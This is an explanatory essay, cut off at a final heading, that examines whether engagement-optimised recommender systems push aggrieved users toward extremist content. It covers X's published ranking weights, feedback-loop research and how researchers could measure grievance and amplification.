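# Recommendation algorithms, dissatisfied users and extremist content: the claim and the data needed to test it

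## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a platform shows each user. YouTube's home page, TikTok's For You feed and Instagram's Reels all use one. These platforms hold far more material than anyone could look through, so the software scores a pool of items, largely by how likely the user is to engage with each, and puts the highest scorers first. Engagement means the user actions that a platform records, such as watching, clicking, liking, replying and sharing. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* (Whittaker, Looney and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 figure from a YouTube marketing director, who told a UK parliamentary committee that recommendations, rather than users' own searches, accounted for about 70% of what people watched on YouTube.

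Many politicians, journalists and researchers believe that recommender systems built to maximise engagement steer people with grievances toward extremist material. They also believe that a feedback loop makes this worse, because the user's clicks change the recommendations, which in turn change the user. Nobody can test this as stated, because it combines several claims and its main terms are vague.

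A grievance is an injustice or loss that a person feels they or their group have suffered, and for which they blame someone. For example, a man who loses his job and blames immigrants for it has a grievance. An aggrieved user is someone in whom researchers found a strong grievance before the exposure they want to study. If researchers survey users only after the exposure, they cannot tell whether the grievance led users to watch the videos or watching the videos caused the grievance.

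Exposure is what the platform shows a user. Researchers count it in impressions, and an impression is one item shown once to one user. Consumption is what the user then watches or reads. The baseline is the feed that a researcher compares the recommender with.

Extremist content is material that promotes hatred of or violence against a group, or the violent overthrow of a political order. The UK government's definition of March 2024 is wider. It covers ideologies based on "violence, hatred or intolerance", including those that only aim to create a permissive environment for others to destroy people's rights or parliamentary democracy. *Combatting new forms of extremism* (2026), a report by the Home Affairs Committee, reprints this definition, which has no legal force. Joe Whittaker, a criminologist at Swansea University, told the committee that the larger platforms have become better at ranking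 extremist content down, but that their algorithms still promote material that is harmful but legal. Whether a study finds fault with a platform may therefore depend on how widely it defines extremist content.

### Where the claim came from

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave the claim its best-known form. In WAMC's *How YouTube Is Changing Our Viewing Habits* (2017), a radio interview, she spoke of people who relied on YouTube's recommendation engine to draw the young and vulnerable to their message. In *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, Tufekci (2018) reported that after she watched Donald Trump's rallies to check some quotations, YouTube began to recommend and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. When she watched Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders on a second account, it soon recommended conspiracy theories about secret government agencies and the attacks of September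 11. She wrote that videos about vegetarianism also led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging to videos about ultramarathons.

Her explanation was that Google earns more from advertising when people stay longer, and that material more extreme than what they started with apparently keeps them watching. She called the result a "rabbit hole of extremism" and compared YouTube to a restaurant that serves ever more sugary, fatty food until its customers' tastes adjust and they ask for more.

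This was thin evidence, which Tufekci openly attributed to Google's reluctance to share data with independent researchers. She relied on Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, who had tracked recommendations before the 2016 election and found that viewers were many times more likely to end up at a pro-Trump video, whichever candidate they began with. She also cited a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that YouTube often recommended far-right or far-left videos to people who watched fairly mainstream news. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called Tufekci's own exercise unscientific but noted that the Journal had reached similar conclusions. However, Chaslot had also helped the Journal, so the two sources are not fully independent, and his finding concerned pro-Trump videos, which are not in themselves extremist content.

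Tufekci's 2018 essay is about viewers in general, including joggers, and does not mention aggrieved users. Grievance appears in later versions of the claim. The Home Affairs Committee, for example, wrote that harmful content online reinforces narratives of grievance and social isolation, with particular risk to children and other vulnerable groups.

Newspapers quickly took up the claim, and governments followed. Whittaker and colleagues list Kevin Roose's *The Making of a YouTube Radical* and an article in which Max Fisher and Amanda Taub argued that YouTube had radicalised Brazil, both from 2019. After the 2019 terrorist attack in Christchurch, the leaders of New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call. Its signatories, including 49 states, promised to review algorithms that may drive users toward terrorist and violent extremist content.

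The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the claim in parliament in June 2026, saying that algorithms drive people to "more and more extreme positions". According to MacroBusiness' *Albanese blames algorithms for Australia's ills* (2026), he described people who start with a mainstream view about ethnicity or faith and end up receiving Nazi-level propaganda.

Journalists and campaigners still run tests like Tufekci's. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* that the Nexus Project, an antisemitism research group, opened several new Instagram accounts and, after less than an hour of watching antisemitic Reels, found almost nothing else in the feed. Meta, which owns Instagram, said the group's work contained inaccuracies and misrepresentations. So the reporter ran a similar test in November 2026, described in *I Created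 a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms* (2026). The reporter followed nobody and liked nothing, but searched for words such as "synagogue" and "rabbi", tapped on some of the hateful posts that came up and scrolled through the accounts behind them. Within 20 minutes, antisemitic conspiracy theories appeared in the home feed. That is good evidence that a new account's feed can fill with such material quickly, but it doesn't establish how much of it another kind of feed would have shown, or whether a person with a grievance would have seen more of it than a curious reporter.

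Doubts about the claim are nearly as old as the claim itself. Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips argued in 2019 that the popular account of YouTube revives the discredited "hypodermic needle" model of mass communication, in which media inject beliefs into a passive audience. They proposed studying supply and demand, meaning what the platform makes it easy to publish and what its audience wants. Axel Bruns thought the related worry about filter bubbles, the idea that personalisation surrounds people with views they already hold, looked like a moral panic. Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev concluded, also in 2019, that YouTube's recommendations led away from extreme channels and toward mainstream ones. Whittaker and colleagues, who review all three, point out that Ledwich and Zaitsev collected recommendations through YouTube's data interface, so the recommendations were not personalised to any user.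 The same weakness affects a study by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues that supported the claim.

Current sceptics mostly argue about remedies. Angus, Burgess and Third (2026), in *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, accept that concerns about algorithms are real but deny that algorithms are villains in themselves. Johnson and Kertai (2026) wrote *Comments to Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security*, which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours technology and innovation, submitted to a parliamentary inquiry into radicalisation on 30 October 2026. They grant that recommendation algorithms pose "legitimate policy challenges" in this context. They support transparency and independent research but oppose broad restrictions, because these would also remove what is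 useful about recommendations.

The two camps agree that research is needed. The Home Affairs Committee wrote in the summary of its report that algorithms push a steady stream of harmful content, and concluded elsewhere in the report that the UK lacks the evidence base to keep up with new forms of extremism. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism, a witness to the committee, said that the internet had played a fundamental role in almost every terrorism case in the country over five years, and that knowledge of what the people involved had consumed was "extremely poor".

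### Five links

The claim becomes testable once it is taken apart. It has five links, and each could fail while the others hold.

1. *Aggrieved users behave in ways the system can detect.* The software needs no label for grievance. It is enough that such users search for, linger on or reply to different things from other people. To refute this link, researchers would survey users about their grievances and then give a good statistical model everything the platform had logged about the same people. If the model could not pick out the aggrieved users better than chance, the recommender would have nothing to respond to. A more awkward result is also possible: the model might succeed only because some aggrieved users already look for extremist material. In that case the system would be responding to a taste for extremism, and grievance would add nothing.

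2. *The system shows them more extremist content than a baseline would.* Researchers would assign aggrieved users at random to the recommender or to the baseline and count the extremist items among their impressions. An equal or lower share under the recommender would refute the link, for that baseline. Counting what people watched would not do, since consumption mixes the system's choices with the user's.

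3. *This amplification is greater for them than for other users.* An equal or larger effect among people without a strong grievance would refute it. Tufekci's original version can do without this link, because in her account YouTube pulls everyone along.

4. *Their exposure grows over time through a feedback loop.* Flat exposure over the weeks of a study would refute this at once. Rising exposure would not be enough to confirm it, because extremists may simply post more after an attack or an election, and then everybody's feed contains more of their work. A loop has two halves, and researchers can test each. They can stop the system from updating on what some randomly chosen users do. If exposure rises just as fast for those users, their behaviour is not driving it. They can also cut the number of extremist items that some users see. If those users go on to click and search exactly as the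 others do, the recommendations are not shaping behaviour. Either result breaks the loop.

5. *Exposure changes beliefs or conduct.* People who already hold extreme views watch more extreme videos, so a correlation between the two cannot establish this link. It would fail if users whose exposure researchers had reduced at random later believed and did the same things as users whose exposure they had left alone. Belief and conduct need separate measurement. UK official guidance describes radicalisation as a person coming to legitimise support for, or use of, terrorist violence, which can happen without any act at all.

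A study too small to detect an effect does not refute any of these links. The problem is worst for changes in conduct. The Home Affairs Committee considered it clear that only a small proportion of the people exposed to extremist content become radicalised, so an average effect near zero could hide a serious effect on a few. To refute the last link, researchers would need to study enough users to rule out such an effect, or at least to set an upper limit on its size.

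Much of the public disagreement arises because people are arguing about different links. Albanese's account depends on growing exposure and changed beliefs. The Instagram tests are evidence about what the system shows. Munger and Phillips mainly dispute the idea that showing people something is enough to convert them, and they could be right about that even if every Instagram feed were as bad as the reporter's.

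### Amplification as a ratio

Amplification is exposure under the recommender divided by exposure under a stated baseline. With exposure measured as a share of impressions:

amplification = extremist share under the recommender ÷ extremist share under the baseline

A value of 1 means that the recommender makes no difference to the share. A value below 1 means that the recommender shows less extremist content than the baseline would. Here is an example with invented figures.

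| | Recommender | Baseline | Amplification | Extra extremist items per 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggrieved users | 4% | 2% | 2 | 20 |
| Other users | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2 | 1 |

In the recommender's feeds, extremist content makes up 4% of what aggrieved users see and 0.2% of what other users see. This twentyfold gap doesn't show that the system singles out aggrieved users, because the same gap exists under the baseline, where it comes from something else, perhaps the accounts these people follow. The recommender doubles exposure for both groups. It therefore amplifies extremist content for aggrieved users, but the claim that it amplifies such content *more* for them is false.

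The recommender could still harm aggrieved users, because doubling a large number adds more than doubling a small one. Here it adds 20 items in every 1,000 for an aggrieved user and one for anybody else. If each extra item carries the same small risk, the added risk is 20 times as large for an aggrieved user, even though the recommender doubles the number of items for both groups. A study should therefore report the difference as well as the ratio.

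Ratios are also unstable when the baseline is close to zero. In the example, the other users would see an average of two extremist items per 1,000 impressions under the recommender and one under the baseline. If the baseline feed happened to contain one more item, amplification would fall from 2 to 1, and if it contained one fewer, the ratio would be undefined.

Shares can also mislead because a recommender built for engagement may keep people on the platform longer. Suppose an aggrieved user sees 200 items a day under the recommender and 120 under the baseline. The extremist shares are still 4% and 2%, but the user sees 8 extremist items a day instead of 2.4, so amplification by count is about 3.3. Tufekci's argument was about time spent on the site, which a comparison of shares would miss.

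### Amplified compared with what?

The 2% in the example depends on which baseline the researcher picked. Suppose the recommender's figure is still 4% and the aggrieved user subscribes to 50 accounts, one of which is extremist. That account posts four items a day, and the other 49 post 46 in total.

| Baseline feed | Extremist share | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological: everything from the user's subscriptions, newest first | 8% | 0.5 |
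| Subscriptions only: the latest item from each account | 2% | 2 |
| Most popular: the most-viewed items on the whole platform | 0.1% (assumed) | 40 |

The same recommender can halve a user's exposure to extremist content, double it or multiply it by forty, depending on which feed it is compared with, and all three figures are correct. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most, and zealots often post a lot. A most-popular feed ignores everything particular to the user, so comparing against it attributes the effects of the user's own subscriptions to the recommender. A subscriptions-only feed seems the fair comparison because it reflects what the user asked for.

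But the platform may have suggested those subscriptions. J.M. Berger observed in 2013 that Twitter recommended jihadist accounts to people who had begun to engage with extreme content, and Gregory Waters and Robert Postings observed the same on Facebook in 2018. If this happened, a baseline made of subscriptions already includes some of the effect of earlier recommendations, so the estimate of amplification is too low.

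Whittaker and colleagues used a different comparison in their own YouTube experiment in early 2019. They set up three identical accounts, each subscribed to the same ten far-right and ten apolitical channels. One then watched mostly far-right videos, another mostly apolitical ones, and the third watched nothing and served as the baseline. YouTube's software also filled the idle account's home page, so the design can show how the system responds to a user's behaviour, which the feedback loop requires, but it cannot show what people would see without a recommender.

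The choice of baseline has become a practical question in Australia. The government's draft online safety bill of September 2026 required platforms to offer "user empowerment tools", which it had yet to specify, and Angus and colleagues describe how press and commentators seized on the idea of a switch to turn the algorithm off. Parliament passed online safety laws with an algorithm feature in November, according to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026). Somebody has to choose the feed that users see when they turn the recommender off, and that feed is a baseline. For the aggrieved user in the example, changing to the chronological feed would double the share of extremist items, while changing to a feed of the most popular items would remove nearly all the extremist ones.

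## How could ranking by predicted engagement lead an aggrieved user to extremist material?

A recommender that correctly predicts aggrieved users will engage with extremist material could lead them to it, even if nobody designed it to do so. X, formerly Twitter, gives the clearest view of how this might happen because it publishes the code behind its For You feed. The marketing news site PPC Land covered the first release of the current code in January 2026. On 13 August, X added the weights it uses to rank posts and the code that filters them, according to the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"; Antipov, 2026).

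The public code may differ from the code X runs. Elon Musk, who owns X, promised in July to invite outside reviewers to check that the two match, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Even an exact copy would not show what a particular person sees, because that depends on the person's history on the platform.

### One feed request on X

When a user opens the For You feed, the software looks up the accounts they follow and their recent likes, replies and other actions. It then gathers candidates, which are posts that might go into the feed. X (2026) describes two main sources of candidates in the notes to its May release. One supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the other searches posts from everybody else. The second source converts the user's history into a list of numbers and each post into another list, then picks the posts whose numbers best match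 the user's. A model learns these numbers from past engagement, so two posts on unrelated subjects can have similar numbers if the same people engaged with both.

Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. A neural network then estimates a separate probability for each action the user might take on each remaining post, including a like, a reply, a repost, a block, a report and a tap on "not interested". X's notes list 15 actions. By August there were about 60, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the code.

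The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

In the August code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20 and a report −234. X keeps changing these weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's thread about the early December release, lists a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. Both writers used AI to read the code, and neither speaks for X.

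The August weights multiply the chance that *this viewer* will like or report the post, not the number of likes and reports it already has. Many people missed this and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Reports are also far rarer than likes, so their weight has to be large to make any difference.

The software then multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author. If one author has several candidate posts, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%. Lowering a post's score without removing it is called demotion. The software also spreads out similar posts. It selects 50 posts, and a separate visibility system then shows each one, hides it behind a warning or drops it. About 35 reach the feed.

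X says that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system and relies on the neural network to determine what is relevant to a user from their engagement. So engineers have not specified which topics matter to which users, and X describes no part of the model that records a user's grievances.

### Three posts and two users

The following example uses X's August weights for three actions. The users and the probabilities are invented.

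Tom has lost his factory job and blames immigrants, while Ana has no such grievance. Both like football clips, but Tom has also been replying to posts about layoffs and reading long threads about crime. The software has the same three items to rank for each of them: a football clip, a news report about factory closures, and an extremist post calling for immigrants to be driven out of town.

| User and post | Like | Reply | Not interested | Score |
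|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom: football clip | 12% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| Tom: news report | 6% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| Tom: extremist post | 10% | 6% | 0.3% | **0.22** |
| Ana: football clip | 12% | 0.5% | 0.1% | **0.04** |
| Ana: news report | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| Ana: extremist post | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | −1.24 |

For Tom and the extremist post, the sum is 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.06 − 43.2 × 0.003 = 0.22. The post ranks first for Tom and last for Ana.

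X estimates the probabilities from other users' behaviour. Suppose it has already shown the extremist post to 1,000 users with histories like Tom's, and 100 of them liked it, 60 replied and three tapped "not interested". Those counts give the percentages in the table. A real neural network doesn't sort users into groups like this, but it relies on the same pattern, which is that people who reply to posts about layoffs and read about crime have tended to engage with posts like this one. Tom's grievance affects the prediction only through the behaviour he shares with those people.

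The discount for accounts the user doesn't follow would cut the extremist post's score to 0.17, which would still rank it above the news report in Tom's feed if the report came from an account he follows. If six of the 1,000 users had tapped "not interested" instead of three, the discounted score would be 0.07 and the news report would come first. But the dislike has to come from people like Tom. Ana would hate the post, which keeps it out of her feed but doesn't affect Tom's.

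People may also reply to a post because they disagree with it, and this formula counts an angry objection the same as praise. A trade unionist who spends the evening arguing with people like Tom might leave much the same record of activity as they do and receive the same post.

### Small gains compound

Tom's reply to the extremist post becomes part of his history, which is used to rank the posts he sees next, and this starts a feedback loop. Suppose that each round of recommendation and response multiplies the odds of Tom seeing an extremist post by 1.3. The odds are the share of extremist posts divided by the share of all other posts. They are easier to work with here than the share itself, because multiplying the share by 1.3 each round would take it past 100% after 21 rounds.

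Extremist posts start at 0.5% of what Tom sees, so the odds that a given post is extremist are 0.005 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.00503. Each round multiplies those odds by 1.3. After ten rounds they have grown by a factor of 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8, and the share is 6.5%. After twenty rounds they have grown by a factor of about 190, and the share is 49%.

Now suppose the platform demotes extremist posts in every round, multiplying their odds by 0.7. The multiplier becomes 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, so their share shrinks.

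| | Multiplier per round | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demotion | 1.3 | 6.5% | 49% | 93% |
| Demotion factor 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Demotion factor 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.03% |

A demotion applied every round shrinks the share only if its factor is below 1 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.77. A weaker demotion only slows the share's growth. A demotion applied just once, at the start, has very little effect. With a factor of 0.7, it would leave Tom at 40% after twenty rounds.

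The figure of 1.3 is invented, and the multiplier may change from round to round. Whether it exceeds 1, and for how long, depends on what drives the loop. The software may be learning from behaviour that it prompted, the user's tastes may be changing, or creators may be making more of what ranks highly.

### The software learns from behaviour it prompted

A recommender records reactions only to the items it has shown. If it shows Tom ten extremist posts and none about gardening, it has plenty of data on his response to extremism but no data on whether he would have enjoyed gardening posts. Ranking makes this worse because people click more on whatever is at the top. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, describes the result as a rich-get-richer process in which top items attract traffic that raises their ranking further. *Feedback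 Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) found in simulations that such a loop makes popular items more popular, and that its effects are generally stronger for users from minority groups.

One person's behaviour can also change what other people see. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) reports two controlled experiments that tested this. US residents recruited online saw lists of ten news items about a single event, with two items for each of five political positions from extreme left to extreme right. The topics were gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. For each topic, participants stated their own position, clicked on one item, and then said whether they would like or share the article on social media.

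The first experiment, in May and June 2025, showed 432 participants the items in random order to measure how people behave when the ranking does not respond to them. Each step up the list made an item about 9% more likely to attract a click. Participants preferred items that matched their own political position. Those at the two extremes said they would like or share the article about half the time (50% on the left, 47% on the right), compared with 30–40% for moderate and centrist participants.

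In the second experiment, the choices of 1,534 participants changed the ranking. In the neutral version, everyone saw the same list and each click added one point to an item's popularity. The engagement-driven version kept separate lists for left, centre and right, and gave an item 101 points instead of one if the participant also chose to like or share it. The researchers ran each version three times per topic, producing 24 separate rankings with about 253 interactions each.

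Under the engagement-driven version, clicks on extreme items from the participant's own side rose by about 20% for both left-leaning and right-leaning participants. Clicks on centrist news fell by 15–20%, and centrist participants showed no significant change. Extreme-right items had an average position of 7.7 out of ten under the neutral version, compared with 3.2 on the engagement-driven list for right-leaning participants. The people with the strongest views did most of the liking and sharing, so the items they favoured rose to the top, where more moderate people on the same side clicked on them.

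The experiment shows that a loop can form even if nobody's tastes change, since each participant met each topic only once. It is weaker evidence about extremism, because the researchers classified items by outlet, and their "extreme" categories include outlets that a news-comparison site labels just "left" or "right". They changed personalisation and the reward for likes and shares at the same time, so only their simulations can separate the two, and these suggest that personalisation matters more. The rise in clicks on "extreme" items was not statistically significant for climate change. With three rankings per version and topic, the experiment was also too small for a significance test that treats each ranking as a single observation, although the pattern held when the researchers grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50.

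In such a loop, an aggrieved user like Tom might be a moderate who sees whatever the most committed people in his group have pushed up the list, or he might be one of the people pushing it up.

### The user's tastes change

Tufekci's analogy of a restaurant whose customers come to want ever more sugar and fat illustrates a different loop, in which users' tastes change. This could happen even if the software estimated those tastes perfectly. Several research groups have studied mathematically what would follow if tastes did change.

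In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a 2019 paper from the AI company DeepMind, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues represent a user's interest in each item or category of items as a number. In their simulations, clicking on an item the system serves typically raises the user's interest in it a little, and not clicking lowers it a little. They call the process weakly degenerate if interest repeatedly moves arbitrarily far from its starting level, and strongly degenerate if it goes toward plus or minus infinity and stays away.

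Their theorems show that interests can degenerate under mild conditions. Weak degeneracy requires a threshold above which interest always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. Strong degeneracy also requires that no single step exceeds a fixed size and that, at the extremes, interest moves outward on average by at least some fixed amount per step. The system must also serve the item infinitely often. Under these conditions, the recommender controls only how fast interests degenerate, and even one that picks at random makes them degenerate, though slowly.

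In a simulation of 5,000 steps, users' interests became extreme sooner when the system knew them exactly than when it had to learn them, and random selection was slowest. A steady supply of new items can prevent this degeneration by limiting how often the system repeats any one item. This may be less effective on a platform like X, where new posts can still belong to the same category. Tom could see a different anti-immigrant post every day.

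Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a paper by researchers at Harvard and Facebook, objected that this model treats items as independent. If Tom's reaction to one post reveals nothing about his reaction to a similar one, the model leaves out the very thing that makes recommendation work. They studied matrix factorisation instead, a standard method that gives each user and each item a list of numbers and scores an item by how well the two match. Their system recommends items at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score:

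probability of recommending an item ∝ e^(β × score)

Here β sets how strongly the system favours high scores. Steady growth in a category's odds could come from a steady rise in its score. With β = 1, if the score rises by 0.26 per round relative to everything else, the odds are multiplied by e^0.26, or about 1.3, each round.

The crucial assumption is that users' preferences drift because exposure reinforces what they already felt. Users like high-scoring items slightly more than the system predicts and low-scoring items slightly less. The researchers proved that, if the items are varied enough, the user and the system are at a resting point only when the user has no preferences at all. Any preference, however slight, grows stronger at every step.

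The proof doesn't establish how fast people drift, and the researchers list the rate as an open question. Drift could be very slow, since in their model it fades once a person has a firm opinion. The proof also can't show that real people drift, because it assumes they do.

Their simulations bear more directly on the claim about extremism. The researchers created 100,000 items, made 1% of them "problematic" and simulated users who initially leaned toward them. The system found the problematic items and recommended them more and more, even when they made up only 0.1% of the total. Ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones served as a "bridge" to them. For Tom, angry but lawful posts about immigration might serve as that bridge.

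Kalimeris and colleagues treat a rising preference as a side effect of trying to satisfy users, but a system could also gain from causing one. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a myopic recommender, optimised for a user's current tastes, with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer period. The long-term system has an incentive to move users toward tastes that are easier to satisfy, perhaps because they are more predictable or the platform has more material for them.

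They tested this on simulated users, whose tastes tend to move toward whatever they expect the feed to offer. The long-term system led nearly all of them to similar tastes. It gained more engagement than the myopic system (7.49 against 5.71 on the paper's scale). The researchers also scored the same choices by users' original tastes. The myopic system scored 1.99 on that measure and the long-term system scored −0.08, so users of the long-term system were choosing things they would not have valued at the start. When the researchers penalised the long-term system for shifting tastes, engagement fell to 5.28 and the score by original tastes rose to 6.21.

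These figures illustrate an incentive but do not estimate how strongly any platform acts on it. Carroll and colleagues designed a setting in which a recommender would benefit from shifting users' tastes, and they note that real settings may not have this property. X's published formula scores each post by the user's predicted reactions to that post, so it is closer to the myopic system. In the simulation, the myopic system also shifted people's tastes, but less.

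All three models assume that exposure attracts people to what they see, or at least to what they already half like. The result can change completely if exposure sometimes repels them. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (Araújo, August 2026) simulates 200 people with opinions between −1 and 1. Each has ten slots for other people's posts, and the platform decides whose posts fill them. A neutral platform ignores opinions, a similarity platform favours people who agree with the user, and a controversy platform favours people at a set distance from the user's view. "Radicalisation" here means only that opinions move away from the centre on average, not that anyone supports violence.

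If people move toward opinions close to their own and ignore the rest, the neutral platform brings scattered groups together and the similarity platform keeps them apart, as the familiar account predicts. Araújo then adds repulsion, so that posts from people whose opinions are more than 0.9 away from the reader's push the reader in the opposite direction. With repulsion, the neutral platform radicalises people most. Their average distance from the centre reaches the maximum of 1.00, against 0.95 on the controversy platform and 0.79 on the similarity platform.

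Suppose the population has split into two camps, at +*y* and −*y*, and let *p* be the fraction of a person's slots that hold posts from the other camp. Posts from a person's own camp have no effect, because everyone in it already agrees, while posts from the other camp push the person outward. The camps therefore move apart at a speed proportional to *p* × *y*. On the neutral platform, *p* is always one half. With camps at +0.5 and −0.5, the similarity platform's formula gives a *p* of about 0.018, so at that moment the camps separate about 28 times more slowly than on the neutral platform.

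Araújo does not treat repulsion as established. Some studies that followed people's social networks over time support it, but controlled laboratory experiments have found little sign of it. Assuming repulsion changes a feed full of like-minded posts from the cause of the problem to the mildest of the three options, so the formal work cannot settle even the direction of the effect.

### Creators make more of what the ranking rewards

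Creators pay attention to which posts succeed. On the day X released its code in January, PiunikaWeb (2026) advised them to write posts that make people want to reply, and to be "slightly contrarian without crossing into spam territory". A creator can follow this advice without any interest in extremism. If hostility toward some group brings in replies, and replies bring in viewers, then more people will post hostile material, and people who are already hostile will post more often.

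X appears to have noticed the problem. Since November it has had labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and it says the ranking ignores predicted replies for posts with the reply label. Mick could not confirm that this is in force, because the last switch is missing from the public code. To catch what it calls "negativity", X has also built, but not turned on, a 70% cut for posts by strangers that attract unusually many reposts or link clicks per like.

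This loop is harder to measure than the others because it changes what is available to everyone. If creators respond to the recommender by producing more extremist posts, a chronological feed will contain more of them too. Researchers who use that feed as a baseline may therefore measure the same amplification even as exposure grows. Stopping the software from updating on Tom's behaviour would not reveal the effect either, since the extra posts exist because of how thousands of other people responded. None of the models by Jiang, Kalimeris, Carroll and their colleagues lets creators respond to what the ranking rewards.

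### What can break a loop

Suppose that Tom tires of extremist posts as they fill his feed, so the multiplier becomes 1.3 × (1 − share) instead of staying at 1.3. This makes almost no difference while extremist posts are rare, and after ten rounds their share is 5.4% instead of 6.5%. After twenty rounds it is 19% instead of 49%. The share then levels off below 23%, the point at which the multiplier would fall to 1, though 23% would still be a lot of extremist material.

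The loop may never start for most users. Automated tests that blindly follow recommendations have tended to reach more partisan or conspiratorial content, but in the records of real users, recommendations do not appear to be the main route to it. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West suggest how both findings could hold in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*. Their simulated users rarely pick niche extreme items, because they get little out of them, and the recommender learns to show such items less. In the example, the multiplier is below 1 for Ana and nearly everyone else, though it could still be above 1 for Tom.

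Exploration means showing some items that the system does not expect to score highest. The system may learn this way that Tom also likes gardening, and gardening posts then compete with extremist ones for space. But Jiang and colleagues found that adding randomness to an accurate system could speed up degeneration, because it helped the system find the items the user was most susceptible to. Exploration can also give extremist accounts exposure. X's August code reserves one slot, around position 15 or 16, for a little-seen post from an account with fewer than 1,000 followers, and that account may be an extremist one.

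Platforms can moderate posts by removing them or by demoting them, which means multiplying their ranking scores by a number below 1. In an experiment on Facebook's video recommendations, Kalimeris and colleagues selected users for whom more than 25% of the videos over a week contained borderline nudity, which the rules allowed. For half of them, 37,000 users, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. Over three weeks, this group saw progressively less of the material than the other half, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. Demotion can therefore work without reducing engagement, at least for this sort of content. But people who watch borderline nudity may be embarrassed by it, and people with a grievance may not feel the same about posts that tell them who is to blame.

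A platform can demote only the extremist material it recognises, and X also treats posts differently depending on whether the user follows their author. In the August code, following an author exempts their posts from 26 of the visibility checks that X applies to accounts the user doesn't follow. It also removes a 0.75 multiplier from the author's original posts, which raises their scores by a third. X has good reason to be more lenient with accounts that people have chosen. But if the recommender introduced Tom to an extremist account and he followed it, X would apply fewer checks to that account's posts just when his interest had grown.

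### Discovering a taste or creating one

Suppose the share of extremist posts in Tom's feed rises from 0.5% to 6.5% over ten rounds. The software could be changing his tastes, or it could equally be learning tastes that were fixed from the start. A new user's first recommendations are suited to an average person. If Tom was always keener on extremist posts than the average person, an accurate system will increase their share as it learns his tastes, and the share will level off once it has learned enough.

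The share may rise in the same way for the first ten rounds whether the system is discovering a user's existing taste or changing it. Later, the share should level off with discovery, while a changing taste may keep it climbing. But satiation also produces a plateau, so the shape of the curve can't show which is happening. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2017) proposes a statistical method for separating the ratings users gave because the system had recommended an item from those that reflect what they liked anyway. The method requires assumptions about how the recommender has influenced the ratings.

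A better method is to observe Tom's reactions to posts that the system did not choose for him. Suppose that a small part of his feed is always random. If he clicks on 8% of the extremist posts there in both the first week and the tenth, his taste has not changed, and the system has detected a taste he already had. If the rate rises from 2% to 8%, his taste has changed.

Even then, something other than the recommender may have changed Tom's tastes. He might have lost his job in the fifth week. This is why Carroll and colleagues compare the shift in tastes under a recommender with the "natural shift" that would have occurred if the same user had received random recommendations throughout. They can simulate the same user under both conditions, but researchers studying real people need a second group of users, randomly assigned to a different feed.

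A recommendation system can do harm even if it only discovers a user's existing taste for extremist posts, because he may never have come across any before, and reading them may affect what he believes or does. Changing the ranking early enough should prevent the system from creating such a taste. But if the user already has it, a different ranking would only reduce what he sees on the platform, and he would still be receptive to the same material if he found it through a friend or a search engine.

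## Who are the dissatisfied users, and how can grievance be measured?

Tom came with a grievance because the example gave him one. With real users, researchers have to find out who is aggrieved, and "dissatisfied" can mean at least four things:

- *Unhappiness with one's life.* A man who loses his job may be miserable and blame nobody.
- *Relative deprivation.* He may feel that he, or people like him, have less than they deserve.
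- *Political distrust.* He may lose confidence in the government, the courts or the police.
- *Resentment of another group.* He may come to dislike or fear immigrants.

A person has a grievance only if they blame someone, so unhappiness alone is not enough. Relative deprivation becomes a grievance when the person holds somebody responsible for it, and distrust of government becomes one when the person thinks the government has wronged them. Dislike of a group is not always a grievance either, since people can dislike a group without believing it has harmed them.

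How a study defines "dissatisfied" affects what it can find. If researchers select users who resent immigrants, many will already like anti-immigrant posts, and that preference is hard to separate from a grievance. If they instead select unhappy users, most will have no grievance, and an effect on the few who do will be hard to detect.

### From deprivation to violence

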